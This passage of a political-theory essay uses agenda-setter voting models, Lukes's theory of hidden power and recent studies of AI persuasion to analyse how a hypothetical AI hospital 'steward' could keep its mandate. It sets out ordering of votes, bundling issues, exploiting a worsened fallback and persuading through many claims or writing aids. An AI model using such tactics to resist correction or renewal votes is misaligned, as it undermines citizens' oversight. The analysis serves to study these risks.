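This leads to what they call a "seemingly perverse" conclusion, that voters may do better if the setter can take something without their approval. If the law granted the steward a mandate of 30, it could win 50 in a vote, whereas a stricter law that required approval for every part of the mandate would let it win 80.

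Romer and Rosenthal applied the point to bills then before Congress that would have made federal programmes justify their budgets from zero at least every five years. They warned that such reviews might strengthen the agencies whose programmes a majority could not bear to lose. A clause that ends the steward's mandate every five years unless voters renew it gives the steward the same kind of bargaining power if the steward writes the renewal proposal, even though the clause looks like a strong correction right. Voters who reject the proposal get the lowest possible fallback, which is the end of the mandate.

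### How good service worsens the fallback

In the 1978 model, the law fixes the fallback, and the setter can't change it. The steward can't change the law either, but the fallback's value to citizens depends on what they could do without the steward.

Ten years ago, ending the hospital mandate would have returned the wards to people who had been running them the month before. The median citizen, who wants a mandate of 40, might have thought that outcome about as bad as a mandate 10 points too large, so the steward could have passed 50. By law, the mandate still ends if voters reject it, but now that the human administrators are gone, rejection would leave hospitals that nobody can staff or supply. If the median citizen thinks that as bad as a mandate 40 points too large, the steward can pass 80, and if they think it as bad as one 60 points too large, the steward can pass 100.

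Romer and Rosenthal's first proposition is that if every voter finds one fallback at least as bad as another, and some find it worse, the setter can pass at least as much when the worse one is the alternative. They give the example of a highway department that must demolish an old bridge to replace it. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis suggests that the right size for the new bridge does not depend on the state of the old one. Yet the more decrepit the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve. If it is bad enough, all three voters in the example would prefer a cheaper new bridge to the one they get, but the department does not offer it.

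Even if the steward neglects nothing on purpose, a no vote becomes more harmful each year that it puts patients ahead of keeping a reserve of administrators. Large majorities for renewal could then be misleading. With a fallback of 0, a steward that asked for 60 when it could have had 80 might win comfortably, and observers would probably mistake the margin for enthusiasm.

### A flying club and Oregon's schools

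Michael Levine and Charles Plott tried agenda control on their own flying club, which had to choose a fleet of aircraft. They arranged the questions to lead members to the fleet they themselves wanted, and the members chose it. In *Agenda Influence and its Implications*, Levine and Plott start from the observation that groups with many alternatives often narrow the choice first and then follow a set procedure. Because one success could be luck, they also ran laboratory experiments. From these, Plott and Levine (1978) concluded in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental".

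The method was to have people vote between sets of options. The model allows for people following different rules. One person may vote for the set that contains her favourite, while another avoids the set that contains the option he fears most. This matters even where there is no cycle. Suppose that of 100 citizens, 40 rank the hospital options K, R, D, another 40 rank them D, R, K, and the other 20 rank them R, K, D. Option R, restricting the mandate, would beat either of the others by 60 to 40. But suppose the steward first asks a question that sounds neutral, whether people want a compromise or a clear decision. The 80 whose favourite is K or D vote for a clear decision, which removes R, and K then beats D by 60 to 40.

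Much of the evidence on fallbacks comes from Oregon, where school districts needed voters' approval each year to spend above a legal limit. Each district's limit grew by 6% a year from a base tied to what it had spent in 1916. The fallback therefore did not reflect what voters wanted in the 1970s, and in many districts it was too low to keep the schools open. Some schools closed for several months after voters rejected the budget.

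Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (*If at First You Don't Succeed*, 1982) studied 111 districts that voted in 1971. They estimated that schools needed a fallback of about $211 a pupil to stay open. Districts just below that amount proposed budgets 14.3% higher than districts just above it, after allowing for income and other differences. The threat of closure raised proposed budgets, though by much less than the jump from 50 to 80 in the hospital example.

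Voters' knowledge of state aid also mattered. The state gave the districts an average of $229 a pupil whether or not their budgets passed, but voters behaved as if about 97% of this money did not exist. The districts could therefore spend it on top of what voters thought they were approving, which raised proposed budgets by roughly 30%. In many places, the same ignorance made closure look more likely than it was, which could add the further 14.3%. If citizens rely on the steward to tell them what would happen after a no vote, an honest mistake that made the outcome look too bleak would help the steward in the same way.

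Voters approved the first proposal in 69 of the 111 districts, the second in 25, the third in 13 and the fourth in 4. The model in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) predicted that a setter exploiting a series of votes would start with a high proposal and then lower it. But of the 42 districts that lost the first vote, 16 proposed exactly the same budget again, 3 asked for more, and only 10 cut their request by more than 2%.

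They may have been counting on different people turning up. Ladha and colleagues cite a Michigan district that rejected a budget and then passed an identical one, apparently because more women with school-age children voted the second time. Some Oregon voters may also have changed their minds as closure approached. A correction vote would be a weak protection if the steward could hold it again and each refusal brought the hospitals closer to a breakdown.

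Districts with low fallbacks may have differed from the others in ways the study missed. A later change in the law gives a better test because it allows a comparison over time instead of between districts. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon guaranteed each district a fallback of at least the previous year's spending. *The twilight of the setter* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2017) found that this "safety net" sharply limited the use of a low fallback to win approval for large budgets. Something else in Oregon could have changed at the same time.

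Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found that among 544 New York school districts in 1975–76, large districts behaved more like budget maximizers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* reports that large Oregon districts used low fallbacks in the early 1980s to get more spending than voters wanted. Perhaps residents of a small district can more easily understand the budget or confront the people who wrote it. If so, a steward that runs every hospital in a society is more like the large districts.

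### Voters who look ahead

So far, voters have chosen whichever option they liked better at each step. But people can also vote strategically, by working out where each choice will lead.

In the earlier example of three equal groups, the steward wants to keep its mandate, so it puts R against D in the first round and saves K for the final. The second group, which ranks the options R, D, K, sees that if R won the first round it would lose to K, the group's least preferred option. The group therefore votes for D, which wins the round and then beats K, so the steward's agenda backfires and its mandate is dissolved.

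A steward that expects this can choose another order. If it holds R back for the final, people see that D would lose to R there, so they treat the first round as a choice between K and R, which K wins.

| First vote | Held back for the final | Winner if people look only at the current vote | Winner if people look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| R against D | K | K | D |
| K against D | R | R | K |
| K against R | D | D | R |

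The steward can still obtain any result, provided it knows which kind of voters it faces. With more options, strategic voting can limit the steward further. In 1984, Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed that a setter that must announce its whole agenda in advance cannot reach any option that the starting point "covers". One option covers a second if a majority prefers the first to the second and every option that beats the first also beats the second. According to *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), this constraint is often tight when policies have many parts.

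Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, considered another way to limit the setter's power, which is to vote on one dimension at a time. If citizens vote separately on the number of hospitals and the training budget, and their views on one don't depend on the other, each vote settles on the median voter's preference. The setter can no longer lead a majority through a cycle by trading a little of one for a lot of the other.

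### Rivals who can make an offer

The steward could pass 80 because citizens could choose only between 80 and 0. If anyone could amend the proposal, someone could propose a mandate of 40, which would beat both. As Romer and Rosenthal point out, the median voter cannot hold out for something better if nobody else can put it on the ballot. They ask, but do not answer, whether competition for the setter's job would restore the median result or leave the setter with some monopoly power. They also note that a controlled agenda has the advantage of always producing a decision, whereas open majority rule may have no stable result.

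In the hospital case, a right to amend might not lead to many rival proposals, since each would still need a cost estimate from the steward. The law could have someone else draft the options, but they would still have to describe a workable alternative to a system that no human now understands.

Real agenda setters also control results less precisely than setters in the models do. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, writes that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Predicting a result requires knowing what the setter and the voters want, what the rules are, whether voters look ahead and what everyone knows. With full information, an Oregon school board would have asked for so much that its budget barely passed. In fact, the typical first vote was 53.5% in favour, results varied widely, and more than a third of first proposals failed. Some of this imprecision protected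 voters, who would have less of that protection against a steward that forecast opinion much better than a school board.

### A setter that can change its next offer

Ali and colleagues reconsidered how much strategic voting protects voters. Shepsle and Weingast assumed that the setter fixes the whole agenda beforehand, but a committee chair can usually see how one vote goes before deciding what to propose next. The setter in Ali and colleagues' model does the same over a limited number of rounds. It can't promise or threaten anything about its later proposals, and the voters foresee everything it will do.

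Their opening example has four policies, W, X, Y and Z. Suppose Z is the present law and the steward likes W best, then X, then Y, then Z. Three equal groups of citizens rank the policies from best to worst: Z, W, X, Y for the first group, X, Y, Z, W for the second, and Y, Z, W, X for the third. All three groups prefer the present law to W.

The way to solve the example is to start from the last vote. If Z is still the law, the steward's best available offer is Y, which the second and third groups prefer to Z. If Y is the law, it offers X and wins with the first and second groups. If X is the law, it offers W and wins with the first and third. Now go back one vote, with Z still the law and Y on offer. People know that rejecting Y today means getting Y tomorrow, and that accepting it means getting X. A majority prefers X to Y, so Y passes. The same reasoning gives the result for every starting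 point:

| Law before the vote | Final result with one vote left | With two votes left | With three votes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | Y | X | W |
| Y | X | W | W |
| X | W | W | W |

With three votes to go, the citizens will end up with X if they reject Y and with W if they accept it. The first and third groups prefer W to X, so they vote for Y, although both would rather have kept Z. Nobody has made a mistake. All three groups would gain by agreeing to reject every proposal, but at the last vote the second and third groups would break the agreement to get Y.

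The general theorem depends on a condition that Ali and colleagues call manipulability, which holds when, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer. If it holds and there are enough rounds, the setter gets its favourite policy whatever the starting point. If it fails, the setter cannot get its favourite from at least some starting points. For a finite list of policies, one fewer round than there are policies is enough. Manipulability isn't guaranteed for such a list, but in the standard model of policy as a point in space, it almost always holds when there are three or more dimensions. It also holds whenever the setter can add payments to some of the voters. Three rounds are then enough under simple majority rule, and being able to offer payments gives the setter its power even if it ends up paying nobody.

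On the single scale from 0 to 100, the condition fails. A steward that starts from a fallback of 0 can get no more than 80, however many votes it calls, because no majority will move from 80 to anything higher. Ali and colleagues point out that a setter in this position can gain by bundling the decision with other issues, even settled ones. The steward might combine its mandate with the location of clinics and the level of hospital charges. This would look like sensible planning, since those decisions do affect each other, but it would remove the protection voters get from deciding one question at a time.

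The theorem covers many legislative procedures, but in all of them one setter makes the proposals, so rival proposers can still protect voters. The result also depends on a deadline. In two earlier analyses that Ali and colleagues cite, voters could reopen the question indefinitely, and the setter had far less power. A setter therefore benefits from "inventing excuses" for a final date. A steward running hospitals would already have a real deadline, because it must order drugs and set staffing for the next year by some date, and whatever mandate stands on that day takes effect.

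## Can a ruler shape what people want?

In the voting models, people's preferences were fixed. The median citizen wanted a hospital mandate of 40, and the steward could only work around that. If it could change what people want, each point it added to the median citizen's ideal, *m*, would add two points to the largest mandate it can pass, which is 2*m* − *q*. With a fallback, *q*, of 30, moving the median from 40 to 50 raises that limit from 50 to 70. If the steward moved the median to 80, it could give up control of the agenda, let anyone propose an amendment and still get 80.

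Shaping what people want is the third face of power. Lukes holds that power is "at its most effective when least observable". He says people accept their place because they see no alternative to it, find it natural or value it, and these three reasons work in different ways.

### Three ways to have no grievance

A person who sees no alternative may still be unhappy. A nurse might find the steward's rosters cold yet never think to ask for a human manager, because she has never met one. Lukes connects such cases with Antonio Gramsci, the Italian Marxist who asked from a Fascist prison how capitalism won the consent of the people it exploited. Joseph Femia, one of Gramsci's interpreters, describes this consent as a range. At one end, people have fully absorbed the rulers' values. At the other, close to the nurse's position, they have only "an uneasy feeling" that an unjust order is the only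 workable one.

People who see a social order as natural don't blame anyone for it. Doctors who grew up with the steward might see a transfer to a distant hospital the way they see a wet summer, as unwelcome but nobody's decision. Before they could blame anyone, they would have to learn that people once made such decisions and could have made them differently.

People who value the order may defend it against critics. Citizens who are proud of their hospitals, for example, might take the training bill as an insult to a system that saved their parents' lives. They are the hardest to argue with because they may be right that the hospitals are good.

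The sociologist Charles Tilly listed other reasons why people put up with rulers who harm them, and Lukes accepts that several usually operate together. People may resist covertly, get enough in return, or expect to lose too much by rebelling. The political scientist James Scott stressed covert resistance, arguing that slaves and peasants pretended to consent in public and dissented in private. Under a steward that punishes nobody, people would have little reason to pretend. But they would get a great deal in return, and benefits such as good hospitals are an obvious rival explanation for their silence.

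Adam Przeworski, whom Lukes also discusses, thinks that a few people can be mistaken about their interests but that "delusions cannot be perpetuated on a mass scale". Workers can see, for instance, whether their wages are rising. This is a good reason to doubt that a steward could hide bad hospitals for long. The argument is weaker for interests that people seldom get to test. For example, citizens find out whether they can still manage without the steward only when they try.

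### The fox and the retired managers

People sometimes stop wanting what they believe they cannot have. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster called the resulting wants adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), taking as his model the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The change relieves frustration, and the person neither chooses nor notices it. Elster distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want less, and from learning from experience. An adaptive preference tends to reverse once the missing option returns, but someone who has lived in both a city and a village and prefers the village will probably still prefer it when a flat in the city becomes available.

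The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum described poor women in India who had come to feel they were owed less because their prospects were poor. Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln, earned less than the men for heavier work and did not protest, because she saw no chance of changing it. In a village without a reliable supply of clean water, badly undernourished women had apparently felt no anger about their condition until a government programme taught them to see it as a problem. Information alone could have made a difference only to the villagers, because they had no standard by which to judge their health, while Jayamma already knew that the men earned more.

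Elster doubted that such cases support Lukes. Subjects' resignation benefits a ruler, but that doesn't prove the ruler caused it, because they may have resigned themselves without any help. A ruler can encourage resignation by bringing up children to bear hardship cheerfully, or by defeating every protest, as John Gaventa argued the powerful had done in an Appalachian mining valley. The steward has done neither. It took over the hospitals and ran them better. Some of the retired managers may still come to remember administration as dull work they never much liked, and then they will not campaign to bring it back.

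### Changing a belief, a priority or a want

Strictly speaking, the fox has changed a belief. He still likes sweet grapes and has decided that these ones aren't sweet.

The same distinction matters in the hospital case. Suppose a citizen votes against a reserve of human administrators. She may believe that it would cause forty deaths a year. If so, new figures could change her vote. She may want the reserve but care more about housing, in which case an end to the housing shortage could change it. Or she may not care whether any human can run a hospital. Then she could know every relevant fact, see every other problem solved, and still vote no.

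To keep the public quiet, a ruler seldom has to change what people want, because changing what they believe can be enough. Someone who hates corruption won't complain about it if they believe officials are honest. Most of the evidence is also about beliefs, or about agreement with a statement, which can reflect a belief, a priority or a want. Unusually, the experiment with X's feed measured priorities, and it changed them only a little.

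### What China's new textbooks changed

The effect of schooling on political views is hard to measure because governments tend to rewrite textbooks when much else is changing too. China's reform of its high-school politics course between 2004 and 2010 is an exception. The government said openly that it meant to shape students' views, and one textbook writer expected the book to "influence an entire generation of young people".

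Provinces switched to the new books in different years, each starting with the class then entering high school. Students in the same province who started a year apart could therefore study entirely different books. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, used this to separate the effect of the books from other influences. They surveyed almost 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces. They checked whether views changed from one class to the next in provinces where the books changed between those classes, and compared this with the same classes in provinces where the books stayed the same.

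Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, thought bribery less common and less effective, and considered China more democratic. They were also more sceptical of free markets and of unconstrained democracy. These views moved by about 10–20% of a standard deviation in the direction the government wanted. A 20% shift would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. The change appeared with the first class to use the books and was not limited to the students who had most recently left school. Students' trust in banks, charities and other people did not change, so the course had not made them more trusting in general.

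Most of these results concern beliefs about how the government works. The reform did less to change what students cared about. They did not identify significantly more with the nation or with a multi-ethnic idea of it. Their support for protecting the environment fell slightly, although the government wanted to increase it, perhaps because they saw environmental protection as a threat to economic growth. This suggests that students were not just reciting approved answers, since they would presumably have done the same on the environment.

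The evidence on behaviour was mixed. Students who had used the new books were less likely to invest in stocks and bonds, which fits their greater distrust of markets, but their political activity did not change significantly. Cantoni and colleagues point out that these students had few chances to be politically active. The sample was also highly selective. Peking University admits students who are very good at learning from textbooks, so other teenagers may have absorbed less.

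### When people can look and don't

Citizens in the hospital case are allowed to read every record the steward keeps, but this protects them only if somebody does. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested whether people use political information once they can get it, studying 1,800 university students in Beijing, where the government blocks many foreign news sites. They gave a randomly chosen group free tools to get around the block for 18 months, and could see which foreign websites these students visited.

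Nearly half of the students never used the tools. Among those who did, almost none spent time on the blocked news sites. Cost was not the obstacle, since even people outside the experiment could buy similar tools for at most $25 a month, and some were free.

Over four months, Chen and Yang also used modest rewards to encourage some of the students to visit Western news sites. These students kept reading after the rewards stopped. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and Yang (2018) reported that the students' time on foreign news rose by 435%. About 23% of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access. If fear of the authorities had kept them away before, they would probably have stopped when the rewards did. Chen and Yang concluded that students had underestimated the value of news they had never read, and Yang told the American Economic Association that "we have to carefully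 think about the demand for information too."

Besides learning about censored events, the students who did the reading became more pessimistic about China's economy, more sceptical of its government and more likely to want changes in its institutions. On a combined ranking of all the outcomes, the median student moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th. More of them planned to leave for graduate school abroad, but according to Chen and Yang, they were no more likely to confront the government directly, for example by protesting. However, voting to correct the steward would not carry the danger that protesting in Beijing does.

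News also spread slowly from the students who read it. When a student who regularly visited foreign news sites learned of a censored event, her roommate became 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Chen and Yang used this figure in a simple model of the whole student population. Censorship remained effective in the model even if many more students got access without encouragement. When every student got both access and encouragement, enough of them started reading the news for it to reach everybody.

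The steward blocks nothing, but its citizens could easily end up like the Beijing students who never opened the tools. After ten years of good answers, they might expect to learn little from a page by retired managers. They might be right, whereas the students were missing news that their own media had hidden. But the citizens could not know whether the page was worth reading without reading some of it.

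### Nine minutes with a persuasive machine

Schooling and censorship work over years. In late 2025, two research teams reported how far a short conversation with AI can move political opinions.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from British adults, who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and, in the average condition, moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially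 disagreed.

The models persuaded people mostly by giving them information. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. In the most persuasive conditions, 29.7% of the models' factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. But telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

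An honest steward might therefore lose little persuasive power by telling the truth. David Rand, who worked on both 2025 studies, warned in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission." The steward could give a worried citizen forty true facts about patient safety and never raise the question of who would take over if it failed.

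The other study, by Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues, dealt with elections. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans each talked with a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, knowing it would try to persuade them. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the shift towards the chatbot's candidate at about 2–3 points out of 100. They say a realistic estimate for political advertising is less than one percentage point. Rand described the chatbot's influence to Scientific American as "not a huge effect".

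The effect was much larger, in double digits, when the researchers ran a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Voters had been hearing about Trump for years, and probably fewer of them had settled views on psychedelics. The question of who could run a hospital without the steward is more like the psychedelics measure.

### Why AI beat the debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48%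 of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words at a time, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

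So the advantage seems to come mainly from the number of claims, and a listener can't easily check so many. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. Citizens who talked with the steward could not rely on their own impressions to notice its honest mistakes.

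In another experiment, the researchers tested whether AI could change what people did. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. The choice involved real money, but it may not have involved a new want. The AI mostly described what donations achieve, and many of the people who gave more may already have wanted to help children.

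### How much of it lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again.

| Persuader | Outcome | Soon after the conversation | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Agreement with a policy | +12.9 points | +1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| Humans | Agreement with a policy | +7.3 points | +0.4 points after 5–10 months, not statistically detectable |
| AI | Gift out of £1 | +21.3 pence | No detectable effect on a new gift after about 4.5 months |
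| Professional canvassers | Gift out of £1 | +6.6 pence | No detectable effect on a new gift after about 4.5 months |

Most of the effect had gone, but more remained than the earlier studies might suggest. In the 2025 experiments on policy, 36–42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month, and Lin's team found about a third. If an effect shrank to 40% of its size every month, only 1% would be left after five months, but the follow-up found about 14%. Opinions may move back quickly at first and then settle slightly away from where they started, although the experiments used different models and issues.

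The changes in attitude lasted for months, which also makes it less likely that people were just being polite to the researchers. But the researchers measured attitudes only with ratings on a scale. Someone who rates a policy ten points higher may have learned something about its cost and still want the same things from her government as before.

A citizen would talk with the steward many times. Suppose she has one conversation a month, and each moves her by 10 points, 4 of which remain a month later. If every conversation worked as well as the first, she would eventually be about 17 points from her original view right after each conversation and 7 points just before the next. Repeated arguments probably become less persuasive, but these experiments did not measure by how much.

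### Borrowed sentences

People can at least be on their guard when they know someone is trying to persuade them, but they may be less careful with a tool that helps them write.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an AI writing assistant that favoured one answer. The assistant changed what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Most did not notice its bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, described the writer's experience: "I'm expressing my own thoughts with some aid."

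Naaman's team published two more experiments in March 2026, with 2,582 participants in all. The assistant suggested about 24 words at a time on subjects such as standardized testing, the death penalty and fracking. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that people's views moved towards the assistant's by almost half a point on a five-point scale. In the second experiment, the researchers had recorded everyone's views weeks earlier, so they could see that individuals had changed their minds. About 30% of users in the first experiment accepted none of the suggestions, and their views shifted too. The views of people who read the same arguments as a list, without the assistant, shifted less.

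About three quarters of the people who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers told some participants about the AI's bias before they started writing and others immediately afterwards, but neither warning changed how far their views moved.

The experiments could not separate several possible explanations. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, or infer their opinions from it. Or the assistant's arguments may be the first ones that come to mind. If people do infer their opinions from text the assistant partly wrote, this is the closest finding in the AI research to what Lukes described, because they come to hold someone else's view as their own. But the researchers measured only short-term effects on single policy questions, and a slight,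 brief shift in opinion on fracking is a much smaller change than losing the wish to govern oneself.

A steward that helped people write would work on far more than one essay. The nurses might use it for a letter to their representative, the retired managers for their web page, and a newspaper for its editorial. Each text would contain a few of the steward's phrases, and its writers would sincerely say that the opinions were their own.

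### Would a sole steward have rivals?

Many social scientists expect all such effects to be small outside experiments. Badouard (2026) notes in *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter* that, since the work of Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld in the 1950s, sociologists have found that the media influence opinion only indirectly. People mostly take their views from those around them, and the members of a group who follow the news pass it on and argue about it. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that AI messages were not clearly more persuasive when they were tailored to the reader or came in a conversation. But in experiments with a very large sample, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that talking with a model moved people 41–52% more than reading a message from it. Both teams found little benefit from tailoring.

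Persuaders would also have difficulty getting people's attention. The experimenters paid people to discuss politics, and few would otherwise choose to spend nine minutes on a dense argument about hospital administration. Vargiu and Nai add that real politics is full of competing messages, which people are free to ignore. If two campaigns use equally persuasive chatbots, one may undo much of the other's effect.

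Suspicion also helps people resist persuasion. In a 2026 experiment, ChatGPT tried over three rounds of conversation to talk people out of misconceptions about economics, and it was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased (*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*). Oddly, suspicion protected people here when warnings about the writing assistant did not. Perhaps people find it easier to resist an opponent in an argument than a helper that finishes their sentences.

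A sole steward would escape many of these limits. It would not have to compete for attention, because people would already be talking to it about their shifts and their health. After ten good years, few would suspect it of bias. Friends and colleagues would still argue with each other, as Katz and Lazarsfeld found that people do, but the best informed among them would have got their facts from the steward. The old nurses could offer another view from memory, but more slowly than the steward and without recent figures.

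People governed by an AI would still have their own experience as a source of information, which no argument can easily replace. If waiting times grew, patients would notice. This protects them much better against an AI that governs badly than against one that governs well while slowly becoming impossible to replace.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides of a contest have equal access to persuasive AI, whoever controls the systems they both depend on can tilt the result by deciding which positions those systems will argue for. In a vote on the hospital mandate, both supporters and opponents would ask the steward for help. It might argue equally well for both, and its effects on opinion might then roughly cancel out. But this can happen only if somebody wants to argue against the mandate and asks for help.

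## How could anyone tell real contentment from contentment that has been produced?

A society whose citizens are satisfied with their hospitals may look just like one in which the governing AI settled every worry before anyone could question its mandate. Critics of Bachrach, Baratz and Lukes doubted that any researcher could tell two such societies apart.

### The case for taking people at their word

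Polsby pointed out that infinitely many things fail to happen in any city, so a researcher who studies non-events has to choose among them. The researcher can pick outcomes that many residents wanted and failed to get. But if residents pursued those outcomes openly, Polsby argued in a passage Lukes quotes, Dahl's study of decisions had a reasonable chance of finding them. The researcher can instead pick outcomes that no resident asked for, but this replaces the residents' opinion of what matters with the researcher's own.

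Polsby also objected to the idea of real interests. A researcher may expect workers to oppose their employers but find that the two agree. If the researcher then decides that the workers have misunderstood their own interests, nothing the workers do can count against the theory. Someone who distrusted the steward could make the same argument, treating each poll that showed patients were satisfied as further proof of how thoroughly the steward had shaped them.

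In *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, Wolfinger (1971) argued that research on nondecisions makes unrealistic assumptions about politics and needs data that are hard or impossible to get. He wrote that even the data researchers can collect do not support sensible conclusions about who has power. If citizens never demand the means to run their own hospitals, their silence could mean that a steward has stopped them or that they don't much care.

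Wolfinger thought Bachrach and Baratz's 1970 definition had made the problem worse, since a decision-maker now seemingly "perpetrates a non-decision every time he wins". It is hard to think of an official act that this definition would exclude. In their Baltimore research, Bachrach and Baratz counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces as nondecisions. They even included the main business association's support for racial integration, because it widened the split between middle-class and militant Black residents.

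Anticipated reactions can restrain the powerful too. Wolfinger cites a study of Seattle in which most leading businessmen favoured a law to weaken unions but were afraid to support it publicly, and it failed. He also cites Mancur Olson's argument that staying out of politics can be rational, because one person's effort rarely changes the result. A nurse who wants a human-run ward might do nothing for that reason, just as people who want a new park do nothing.

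Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, argued that the concept of nondecisions is confused because it combines covert control, in which somebody keeps a matter off the agenda, with the mobilization of bias, in which rules and habits do so without anyone deciding. He thought the ordinary study of decisions could deal with whatever the concept usefully covered. He added that a bias can work against the people in charge, whereas the 1970 definition includes only what protects them. In the hospital case, the rule that every proposal needs a cost estimate is a bias, while the steward's choice to delay one estimate would be covert control.

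Bachrach and Baratz replied in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975) that Debnam had contradicted himself by saying both that researchers could observe such acts with ordinary methods and that the acts were non-events nobody could observe. But they also suspected that their own idea of interests was too narrow for a society with no dissent at all, perhaps because it included only what people consciously want.

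Lukes's idea of real interests avoids that limit, but critics found it condescending. The British political scientist Colin Hay accused Lukes of reviving the Marxist idea of "false consciousness", people's failure to see where their own interests lie, and so of treating ordinary people as dupes while a detached academic discerns what is good for them. The objection has some force in the hospital case, because patients who have spent weeks on the wards know things about the steward's care that a theorist of power doesn't.

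### What people would have done otherwise

Lukes answers that hidden power may exist even where it is hard to prove, and he points out that Dahl relied on similar reasoning. The claim that a mayor prevailed over a group of businessmen implies that they would have got something else without him. Every claim of power contains such a counterfactual, a statement about what would otherwise have happened. In an open conflict, the losers supply it by saying what they wanted. Where nobody objects, Lukes requires other evidence for the counterfactual and an account of the mechanism that kept people from acting.

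In the hospital case, the mechanism might be that the steward answered forty worried managers separately, so none heard about the others. A researcher could establish this from records and still not know what the managers would have done if they had known about each other. They might have started a campaign, or they might have met, talked it over and taken it no further.

Citizens might also stay silent both because the hospitals are good and because the steward's forecasts discourage every campaign. If each cause is sufficient alone, the silence would continue after the forecasts stopped. Lukes would still say that the steward had exercised power, in what he calls the "operative" sense, even though it did not change the result. An experiment that removed only the steward's influence would not detect that power.

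Wolfinger's dilemma is easier to handle as a question of probability. If silence is equally likely whether contentment is real or produced, observing it does not help us distinguish them. We need an observation that is more likely in one case than in the other. Suppose we initially consider the two equally likely, and one region then gets advisers who do not depend on the steward. If the region's contentment was produced, we expect a 60% chance that people will start asking for trained administrators, and if it was real, 10%. Such a demand would raise the probability that the contentment was produced from 50% to about 86%, and continued silence would lower it to about 31%. To justify the 60% and the 10%, we would have to estimate them from other places where something similar had happened.

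Lukes looks for such evidence in India's caste system, which outsiders have often assumed everyone in it accepts. Low castes regularly tried to rise by adopting the diet and rituals of the Brahmins, the highest caste, although the system in theory forbade this. This evidence is ambiguous, because people who try to climb a hierarchy may accept it. Mass conversions are better evidence. At various times, large numbers of Untouchables, the people at the bottom of the system, became Muslims, Christians or Buddhists because those religions proclaimed equality. Lukes thinks that evidence of this kind can support a counterfactual but never settle it.

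He takes another approach from Gramsci, who suggested watching what people do in abnormal times, when a power over them weakens. Gramsci's example was the Church, which suffered enormous losses when the French Revolution cut its contact with believers. But those people were still subject to influence, since the Revolution's leaders had strong views of their own about religion.

### Who decides what people really want?

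Lukes argued in 1974 that people themselves determine what their real interests are. Those interests are what they choose under "relative autonomy", in particular independently of the power in question, for example by taking part in democratic decisions. So neither the steward nor its critics could declare that citizens really want a reserve of administrators. Citizens would have to consider the matter themselves, at a time when the steward had little influence over them.

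Ted Benton objected in 1981 that an observer must still work out what people would choose in conditions that may never exist. He asked how much of a ruler's influence must be removed before a choice counts, and how anyone could know that a third party had not taken the ruler's place. Citizens who stopped consulting the steward about administrators might instead consult the retired managers, who want their profession restored. Benton also doubted that the person making the imagined choice would be the same as the real person. If a nurse had grown up without the steward, she would have had a different education and probably a different job, so her wishes in that life might reveal little about what she wants in this one.

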